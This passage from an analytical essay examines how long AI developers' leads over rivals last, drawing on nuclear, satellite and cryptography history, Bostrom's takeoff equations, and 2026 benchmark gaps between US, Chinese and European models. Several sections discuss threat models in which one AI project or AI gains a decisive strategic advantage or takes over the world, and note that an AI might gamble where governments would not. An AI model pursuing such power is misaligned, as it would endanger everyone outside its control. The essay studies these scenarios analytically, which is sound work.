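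Ord's leak times seem plausible, but the Soviet case shows that a rival with the leader's ideas can still be years behind. Fuchs's detailed description reached the Soviet Union within three months of the first American test, but the first Soviet test came almost four years after the description arrived. Ord distinguishes "insight", the breakthroughs that talented people can produce suddenly, from "grind", the steady work that money and labour can buy. Even with the stolen insight, the Soviet Union still had to do the grind, and scientific work had accounted for only about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost.

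An AI developer that learned a rival's training method but lacked the chips to use it would be in a similar position. If it already had the chips, Ord would be right and the lead could disappear in weeks.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb shows even more clearly that a follower may wait for its rival before making an effort. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists told Beria that such a weapon was probably possible, and he did nothing. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop one. The Americans had not built anything yet, but the announcement alone prompted Beria to ask for draft orders straight away, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

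The first American two-stage test, in November 1952, had much less effect because the Soviet leadership did not understand what had happened. Holloway cites a memo to Georgy Malenkov, the new prime minister, that left open whether the explosion had been thermonuclear and did not give its power. Holloway thinks the spur was the American tests of spring 1954, when Soviet aircraft collected radioactive debris. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb in November 1955. If he is right, about 16 months of the 36-month lead passed before the Soviet leadership knew there was something to catch up with, and catching up then took only about 20 months.

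Before the test, Kurchatov and others wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought so because of the size of the American explosions. Holloway takes this as a sign that the Soviet scientists worked out the design themselves. They had learned how powerful a bomb could be, so they could infer that a way to build it existed.

Stolen information could also be misleading. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, which later proved a dead end. The Soviet authorities gave it to a group under Zeldovich but not to another group that included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov devised the layered bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1953, and Holloway finds no evidence that intelligence contributed to it. An AI developer that copies its rival too closely could inherit the rival's mistakes.

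### The satellite race

The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. Nobody could have designed and built a satellite launcher in that time, but both countries already had rocket programmes. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in rocketry after the war and built on what it had taken from Germany. Wernher von Braun, who had developed Germany's wartime V-2, led the American army's rocket team. In 1955 both governments had announced plans to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

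The two countries started at almost the same time, so the gap between them came mostly from choices and luck. The American government had given the job to a navy programme, Vanguard, whose rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957 in its first attempt to orbit a satellite. The army team then reached orbit with a rocket based on one that had flown in September 1956. If the government had chosen the army's rocket, the Americans might have gone first.

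The satellite gap is some evidence of how close two well-funded projects will finish if they start together, but it is poor evidence of how quickly technology spreads. Today's leading AI developers resemble the satellite teams more than the bomb projects, since none of them has to be persuaded that advanced AI is possible or important. But if one of them secretly found a much better approach, its rivals would start late on it, and the gap could be closer to the one for the atomic bomb.

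The response to Sputnik also differed from the response to Hiroshima. Barnhart argues that a state racing for prestige may gain little by repeating a rival's achievement, because copying can make it look like a latecomer. It has reason to try something harder and more impressive. The United States launched a satellite soon after Sputnik, but it later chose a different goal, going to the Moon. A follower that responds this way may never close the original gap, though it may well end up ahead.

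### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography, Bostrom's example of an invention that needed no new factories, lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to share a key. In the RSA scheme, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the original primes, which are extremely slow to work out from a large enough product.

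Academics published the first practical methods of public-key cryptography. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's way of agreeing on a secret key appeared in 1976, and RSA appeared in 1978. In 1997 the British government confirmed that mathematicians at GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, had found equivalents earlier, Clifford Cocks of RSA in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson of Diffie–Hellman in 1974. GCHQ's lead was therefore about two years for Diffie–Hellman and four or five for RSA.

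That lead was as long as many of the weapons gaps, although the follower needed only pencil, paper and a good idea. The academics did not know that anyone had solved the problem, and few people outside government worked on cryptography. They had no rival to fear, and no visible event, such as an explosion or a satellite launch, had revealed that a solution existed. Almost the whole lead came from the difference in starting times, not from slower work by the academics.

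The atomic scientists struggled to keep even the existence of their work secret. Ord describes how Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known scientists stopped publishing in journals. GCHQ could hide its work more easily because its mathematicians had no public research record that would suddenly stop.

For AI, this suggests that a secret method could stay secret for years if nothing revealed that it existed. A company that sells access to a much better system shows its rivals that some method produces those results, much as Soviet physicists knew a method existed once they heard that a reactor could run on natural uranium. A developer that keeps its best system to itself might hold a longer lead, but it would lose the sales.

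GCHQ also gained little from its lead, since it hardly used public-key methods before academics rediscovered them. The example is also problematic as evidence, since historians know about the lead only because the British government chose to reveal it. A similar lead that a government kept secret permanently would not appear on any list.

### Large software projects

Gaps between large software projects are rarely clear enough to measure, but we can still say something about why leads open and close. Katja Grace suggested checking whether engineers at different organisations talk to one another, whether they change employers, and whether some projects get too far ahead for others to follow.

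The first two are familiar from the bomb project, where know-how spread through people as well as documents. The Soviet Union brought roughly 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for Soviet reactors, and received the country's highest honour after the 1949 test. Software engineers can move for a higher salary, so an AI company may lose know-how without any theft.

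Grace's post also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher. Hanson said he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another. He thought getting many details right mattered more in most big systems. If that holds for AI, no single secret would be as useful as Fuchs's description of the bomb. A rival would have to learn hundreds of small things, many of which it could pick up from published papers or new employees. Leads would then rarely become very long, but one stolen document would not end them.

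Developers can also choose how much to publish. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the short-term effects of openness are mostly good for society, while the longer-term strategic effects are complicated. He separates openness about source code, science and capabilities from openness about safety techniques. Publishing a better training method helps followers catch up, but publishing a better safety technique makes it easier for every project to be careful, so it can shorten the safety delay without shortening the lead.

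### How short the average lead can get

Bostrom's minimum applies to the average lead, so any particular lead could still be only days. Faster diffusion brings finishing times closer together, but luck and the quality of staff still affect when a project finishes, so two rivals could not always finish together unless they arranged to.

Bostrom's other reason for a minimum is that a rival needs time to switch to a better approach. How much time depends on what the rival has to change. The Soviet reactor designers replaced an unworkable layout almost at once, because it existed only on paper. The American programme went two years without considering that a bomb would need fast neutrons, and corrected the mistake when the British explained it. Changing approach takes longer after a project has built things. Both the American and the Soviet teams settled too early on one basic design for uranium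 centrifuges and gave up when it failed. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work using techniques that had existed all along, and the centrifuges became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods of separating uranium.

In the 2014 reading group, Larks doubted that a rival with the leader's code would need months to catch up. Larks conceded that the leader might disguise the code or guard the computers it ran on, but thought that a government with surveillance good enough to get the code could afford a team to reverse-engineer it. The Soviet case suggests that having the plans is not enough to catch up quickly, since Kurchatov had a detailed description of the American bomb and still needed almost four years to make one.

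A rival that stole a finished AI system could skip most of the slow work that delayed the Soviet Union. Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, whereas the file that holds a trained AI model already contains the result of the computing that went into it. Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training the original. Bostrom notes in an endnote that an AI capable of improving itself could be especially easy to steal, because a thief could send it electronically or carry it out on a memory device.

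Some delay would remain. A follower can be slow to accept bad news, as Filan suggested. Beria's distrust of the British report, for example, helped delay the Soviet project by about a year. The stolen copy would also match the leader's system only as it was on the day of the theft. To keep up, the follower would have to steal each new version or train its own successors, which requires data centres as large as the leader's.

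## How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

A follower six months behind the frontrunner may be almost its equal or have no chance of competing, depending on how much the frontrunner's system improves in six months. If both projects follow the same path and capability doubles every T months, a frontrunner with a lead of L months is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its follower.

| Time for capability to double | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
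|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.01 times | 1.07 times | 1.3 times |
| 18 months | 1.04 times | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times | 17 million times |

Growth would presumably hit physical limits before reaching the last figure. Still, drawing a conclusion about power from Bostrom's historical gaps between projects also requires an estimate of takeoff speed. The essay *The Polarity Problem* likewise compares how quickly the first power-seeking AI gains power with the lag before the next one appears. If the first AI gains power fast enough, it can stop the others before they can defend themselves.

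### Bostrom's growth equation

In Chapter 4 (page 65) Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a project doubles its effort while the remaining improvements become twice as hard to find, progress continues at the same speed.

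Bostrom calls the equation qualitative because nobody has specified how to measure intelligence or effort. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the reading group's post on the chapter, one reader asked why the relationship should be a fraction. Bostrom had introduced it only as a function that rises with effort and falls with difficulty. The objection is fair for any number calculated from the equation, but it doesn't change the direction of the effects.

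The effort to improve a system comes from the system itself, the project's staff, and everyone else whose work the project can use. At the crossover, the system's contribution overtakes the other two combined. Each improvement adds only a little to the effort behind the next one before the crossover, but adds substantially after it. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, capability grows exponentially, as in the table above.

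Bostrom suspects that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, will fall around human level. If one missing insight has been holding a project back, finding it could bring rapid progress. A system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project could also buy more hardware. If its first system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power.

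Readers of the chapter thought most of these gains would already have been used up, because a project building a system that could read that fast would have it read the internet during development. Later practice supports this objection. Developers now train language models on much of the public internet from the start, and their training runs already fill large data centres.

That leaves growing effort as the main argument for a fast takeoff. Bostrom expects money and researchers to go into any project that shows promise, and later expects the system to take over the work. The reading group's post tested the first part of this argument on renewable energy, where public funding jumped in the early 1980s after the 1979 oil crisis. The pace of progress hardly changed by most measures, and some measures followed almost straight lines. A commenter offered genome sequencing as a case where costs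 fell quickly after funding rose. So money probably speeds up some fields much more than others, and the argument for a fast takeoff depends a good deal on which kind AI is.

Bostrom also gives a numerical illustration of what happens after crossover. He supposes that outside effort stays constant and that capability doubles every 18 months until then, with recalcitrance falling as the system improves. If I is the system's capability and c is the outside effort, growth after crossover is

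dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at crossover. The equation would make capability infinite at 18 months, so it must stop holding before then.

If two projects follow this path six months apart, then when the frontrunner reaches crossover, it is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. That ratio grows to 1.7 six months after crossover, 2.3 after 12 months, and almost 8 after 17 months, even though the follower is still exactly six months behind.

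### The same six months at three speeds

Bostrom argues that the faster the takeoff, the less likely two projects are to go through it at the same time. Even if their takeoffs overlap, the leader may finish much further ahead than it began, so a balance of power isn't guaranteed. He compares this to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the first one passes the top and starts down the other side.

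Bostrom's example (page 82) is a takeoff that lasts one year, with nine months from human level to crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The frontrunner starts six months before the follower.

- In month 0, the frontrunner reaches human level.
- In month 6, the follower reaches human level, and the frontrunner is two thirds of the way to crossover.
- In month 9, the frontrunner reaches crossover. The follower is three months into its takeoff.
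- In month 12, the frontrunner reaches strong superintelligence. The follower still has three months to go before crossover.
- In month 15, the follower reaches crossover.
- In month 18, the follower would reach strong superintelligence, if the leader had let it continue.

The two takeoffs overlap for six months, but Bostrom concludes that the leader would still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Any pause by the leader would shorten its three-month lead.

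The leader reaches superintelligence before the follower reaches crossover whenever its lead is longer than the time from crossover to superintelligence, however long the earlier stage takes. In Bostrom's example this final stage takes three months, and five of his six historical gaps are longer than that; the exception is the one-month gap in human spaceflight. To finish before the follower even started, the leader would need a lead longer than the full twelve months, and only three of the six gaps are that long.

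Keeping the same proportions and the same six-month lead, but changing the length of the takeoff, gives the following.

| | 12-day takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 20-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches crossover | Day 9 | Month 9 | Year 15 |
| Leader finishes | Day 12 | Month 12 | Year 20 |
| Follower's position when the leader finishes | Almost six months from starting | Three months short of crossover | Six months from finishing |

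In the 20-year case, the follower is far past crossover when the leader finishes, and might be strong enough to protect itself. But a six-month lead could still matter if most of the growth came at the very end.

Katja Grace pointed out that before crossover, during the first nine months of Bostrom's example, most of the improvement comes from outside the system, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. The follower can use much of the same outside work, so its lag could shrink during the longest part of the takeoff, whereas Bostrom's example keeps it at six months throughout.

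The crossover might also come late. In an example from the reading group's post, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use. If its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. To reach crossover, a company would need products that did most of the work of making its next products. An AI that does research is a much better candidate than a search engine, but it may still depend for a long time on chips, electricity and data that others supply.

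### Can one project outgrow everyone else?

In his guest section for the reading group in 2014, Paul Christiano also thought the scale of the task put a small project at a disadvantage. Its technology might be better, but the rest of the world does far more research, and a small group normally falls behind unless its advantage makes up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

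A 10,000-fold gain would let a project that spent $1 billion a year produce $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of world output in 2014. A project that spent $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to produce as much.

In the comments, diegocaleiro objected that the project would not need half the world economy, since it might only need to beat the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal resources faster than the world created them. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the project with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company would be to steal theirs.

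Christiano allowed one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself holding 90 percent. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming. So Christiano and Bostrom agree that a very sudden jump in capability would give one project a decisive advantage, but they disagree about whether to expect such a jump.

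### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019, in a post that AI Impacts republished, that one project could dominate even without a jump in capability. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to take over the world.

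He argued from military history that, since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country has several times been able to defeat the entire world of 30 years earlier. A single warship of a new type could beat a whole fleet of the old type, and a fighter could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910 on chess's Elo rating scale, a gap at which the stronger side wins about 90 percent of the time.

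If progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years of progress takes three years. At 100 times, it takes about four months. Bostrom's list suggests that leads of that size are common between technology projects, so an ordinary lead might be enough for 30 years of progress.

A leader also has to keep its lead while everyone else is innovating. Kokotajlo argued that a project can use all the public ideas and keep its own ideas secret. It then has access to more ideas than any rival, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. He did not expect spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, because people and institutions would still do much of the spying. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought technology leaks much more from a whole economy than from one AI project.

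In his illustrative story, the leading companies become secretive early in the transition. The best of them is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But he assumes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which makes six months worth only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

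The historical comparison has weaknesses. One commenter doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because its tanks would have run out of fuel and the older industry could not have supplied more. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have taken western Europe first and then rebuilt its economy there. The same commenter said the American invasion of Afghanistan involved a gap of close to 30 years, since many of the weapons there dated from the war with the Soviet Union. The United States had an enormous military advantage but still failed politically.

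Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive technological lead. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition's technology was better in many ordinary ways, such as its guided bombs and night sights. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

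The atomic bomb is a harder test from Bostrom's list, because the United States was the only country to have it for 49 months and did not take over the world. Readers in Grace's group argued about whether it could have. JoshuaFox thought an early attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, might have succeeded. Lumifer answered that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Larks added that a government facing even odds of world control or destruction would probably refuse the gamble, while an AI might take it. The bomb seems to show that a four-year lead in one weapon is different from a four-year lead in everything, which is the kind of lead Kokotajlo's comparison needs.

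Kokotajlo's 30-year figure is also hard to apply to small projects, because it comes from the largest countries, which began with a big share of the world's resources. One reader noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year has about 1/100,000 of the world's income, so it would need roughly 17 doublings to match everyone else. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's resources and ruled it three years later, and that Francisco Pizarro later did much the same in Peru. But both men had help from local allies and from diseases to which the Spaniards were immune. Kokotajlo accepts the point about allies and thinks an AI could find some too.

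Christiano objected that hoarding is expensive, because a company that keeps everything secret should fall behind one that sells its technology and can spend the revenue on more research. Kokotajlo answered that investors already supported AI companies through years of losses, including DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He later conceded that this would get harder in a boom, because last year's investors would be poor compared with this year's.

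Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could sell the use of its systems without revealing how they work, as Google does with search. The leading AI companies now usually do this, which removes much of Christiano's objection. Kokotajlo also thought a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

Kokotajlo thought that if the followers united, they would struggle to keep their discoveries from the leader, because secrets leak more easily when more people share them. Christiano expected such a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, with companies trading what they had.

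### Where the acceleration comes from

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he said none of the commenters had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone then becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and catches up on those 30 in less than four months. Kokotajlo had assumed that the lead needed for dominance would shrink as progress sped up, from 30 years to three. But the actual lead shrinks by the same factor, so the leader is no closer to dominance.

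Bostrom compared competing projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project drives its own progress, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research that everyone can use is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

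Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought dominance was possible. He guessed that one company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies.

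A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas after all, since a better weapon is better even if a rival could quickly copy it. Kokotajlo said it might. If so, the original argument regains some of its strength, because a lead in ideas can grow while the lead in time stays fixed.

How much capability a lead of months yields depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and who gets to use it. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecast that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year, a gain of more than 100,000-fold and comparable to the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He considered limits on computing power for experiments, the need for human work alongside AI, and the growing difficulty of finding better algorithms, and judged that none would definitely slow progress much.

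That is a speed-up of at least ten times. Suppose two projects are six months apart when the frontrunner first gets its automated researchers, and the follower gets equally good ones only when it reaches the same point. In those six months the frontrunner does five years' worth of ordinary research, so the follower is that much research behind even though the lead is still six months.

Suppose instead that the frontrunner sells its automated researchers to everyone on the day it finishes them, and the follower can use them equally well. The follower then covers the original six-month gap in about 18 days. The same tenfold speed-up has opposite effects depending on whether the frontrunner keeps its best system to itself.

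Computing power complicates both cases. An AI researcher can propose thousands of experiments, but running them takes chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, a follower with more chips could overtake a frontrunner with better ideas. A reader made a similar point about Kokotajlo's warships, arguing that the ability to build mattered most because when a new type appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it and the race started over.

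### Leads that grow through the economy

A lead can also compound without any AI improving itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma defines the term as an early lead that compounds until the follower can no longer restore the balance by changing its policies.

His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads to the follower, and a shortage of hardware can hold back the leader.

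Leaving out hardware and some constant terms, the core of the model is two equations:

Growth of the quality gap = a × quality gap + b × use gap

Growth of the use gap = c × quality gap + d × use gap

Here a and d describe how each gap would change by itself, while b and c describe how strongly each gap widens the other. A positive a corresponds to the intelligence explosion, in which better AI directly speeds up further improvement. But the gaps can widen even if a and d are both negative.

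For example, suppose each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, so a and d are −0.2, and the two gaps start out equal. If b and c are 0.1, each gap shrinks by about 10 percent a year and the follower gradually catches up. If b and c are 0.3, each gap grows by about 10 percent a year, even though knowledge spreads just as fast. A follower can therefore copy the leader fairly quickly and still fall further behind, because the leader earns more from its AI and learns more from using it.

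This partly answers Christiano, who expected a company that sells its technology to outgrow one that hoards it. The same feedback could make the biggest seller the winner, so a leader could gain enormous power without secrecy or any sudden jump.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, because nobody knows the real values. In some, the spread of knowledge and slow investment eroded the lead, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. One of his measures of dominance was the number of cases where the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. He assumes that AI can do all human work, works reliably, and stays under control, so the model leaves out the danger that safety work is meant to prevent. The gaps in the model are also between whole economies, and they may take much longer to open than gaps between two AI companies.

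Sytsma found that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small. When the lead grows through use and investment, the follower can delay the leader's dominance or prevent it altogether. Once an intelligence explosion is widening the gap, the follower's efforts generally have little effect.

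## How far apart AI developers are now

Bostrom found it hard to measure gaps between software projects. Today's AI models are easier to compare because researchers can give them all the same tests, called benchmarks. Several organisations convert the scores into leads in months, and their estimates depend a good deal on the conversion method.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using data up to August 2026, it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

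There are two ways to calculate a lead from these scores. Date matching counts the months between the day any model first reached a given score and the day the follower reached it. Bostrom's gaps for bombs and satellites are also differences between dates. Score conversion divides the difference in points by the yearly trend.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to score at least that much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so date matching gives a lag of 4.4 months. This slightly understates the lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. Counting from the previous record holder, which came out on 5 February and scored 156.2, gives 5.3 months, which slightly overstates it. Score conversion gives a lag of 5.2 months. Epoch's trend line was at 163.4 on the day Kimi K3 came out, 6.1 points above Kimi K3's score, and it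 rises 14 points a year.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the same three options and prefers the trend line because companies release models only every few weeks or months. The choice hardly matters for Kimi K3. The uncertainty in its score matters more, since Epoch's 90 percent interval of 154.7 to 159.7 converts to a lag of three to seven months.

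In other cases the two methods give very different answers. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best earlier score was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gap is a lead of a little over four months. But about a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so by date matching Anthropic's lead was only about a week. OpenAI must have had its next model almost ready when Fable 5.2 came out, so the five-point gap mostly reflected which company had released a model most recently.

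The rate of 14 points a year may also be out of date. The best score rose at about 27 points a year between Claude Fable 5 in June, which scored 162.5, and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, a five-point gap is about two months. Epoch also revises old scores as new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, had 144.6 points in an earlier Epoch AI dataset and 146.5 in the newer one, a difference of about a month and a half at 14 points a year.

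### The leading companies

Measured by date matching, Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI through the first half of 2026. It took 18 weeks to match OpenAI's record from December 2025, 16 weeks to match the one from February, 14 for March's and 7 for April's. Claude Fable 5 then put Anthropic ahead in June. The 18-week lag would have been eight weeks if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored a tenth of a point higher in February, when it fell 0.09 points short of the December record.

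Google held the record in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI beat it 23 days later. By the end of August 2026, Google had not matched OpenAI's March score.

The table applies both methods to the best model each of seven other companies had released by then. Lags are in months, measured on the day each model came out.

| Company | Best model | ECI score | Date matching | Score conversion |
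|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
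| Mistral (France) | Mistral Medium 3.5, 28 April | 142.5 | 16.3 | 15.3 |

Score conversion gives longer lags for the summer models because no company beat Claude Fable 5's score in July or August while the trend line kept rising. Google's lag is probably also too long because Flash is its line of smaller models. Even allowing for that, the two best Chinese companies were level with Google, xAI and Meta, so only OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of China that summer.

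### The United States and China

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar figure from its own tests, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrows its method from research on exams. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then compared the American and Chinese trends. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve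 about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results made the model look only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included some that were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained for them. One is PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two models were within three points of each other on three sets of competition mathematics problems. CAISI's estimate of eight months looks more trustworthy than DeepSeek's two months. Date matching on the ECI supports CAISI's estimate, giving a lag of 8.5 months and also identifying GPT-5 as the equivalent American model.

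The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a somewhat shorter gap. According to the broadcaster NDTV, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Analysts had not expected a Chinese company to match Claude Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026), but Kimi K3 arrived sooner. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month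 gap no longer held.

Estimates that short come from comparing Kimi K3 with the newest model it can match instead of the oldest, which makes the gap look smaller. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found Kimi K3 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had come out seven and twelve weeks earlier. The ECI scores of Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 are also almost equal. But OpenAI had already reached that level in March, before Opus 4.8 came out.

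The gap also depends on the skill. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end coding but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

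A lag averaged over many skills may therefore hide the lag in the skill that matters. Someone worried about a rival's hacking ability would want to know the lag in hacking, and would not be much reassured or alarmed by how well the rival builds websites.

Estimates of the overall gap still varied widely in late 2026. A report by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, put China three to 12 months behind, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

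### Open models and Europe

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained models' files for anyone to download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their best models private and sell access. Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open and closed models for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of eight ECI points. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and the gap at seven points.

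At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months, not four. Part of the difference is that the best score recently rose faster than that. It gained 6.6 points between December 2025 and April 2026, or about 18 points a year, and at that rate eight points is a little over five months. Estimates based on one organisation's figures for the same models therefore range from four months to almost seven.

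Open models limit how far behind anyone with enough computers can be. A company in any country can download Kimi K3 and have a system about as good as the best one from a few months earlier, though the company would not be able to make the next one.

Europe is the furthest behind of the places considered here. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, put European AI companies six to 12 months behind the frontier. The ECI scores suggest a longer lag for Mistral, the French company in the table. Its April 2026 model, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, a lag of 15 or 16 months. The true lag could be somewhat shorter, because the model may not show everything the company can do. Europe's lag also depends on what counts as European, since Epoch AI has listed some Google DeepMind models under both the United States and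 the United Kingdom.

### What public scores leave out

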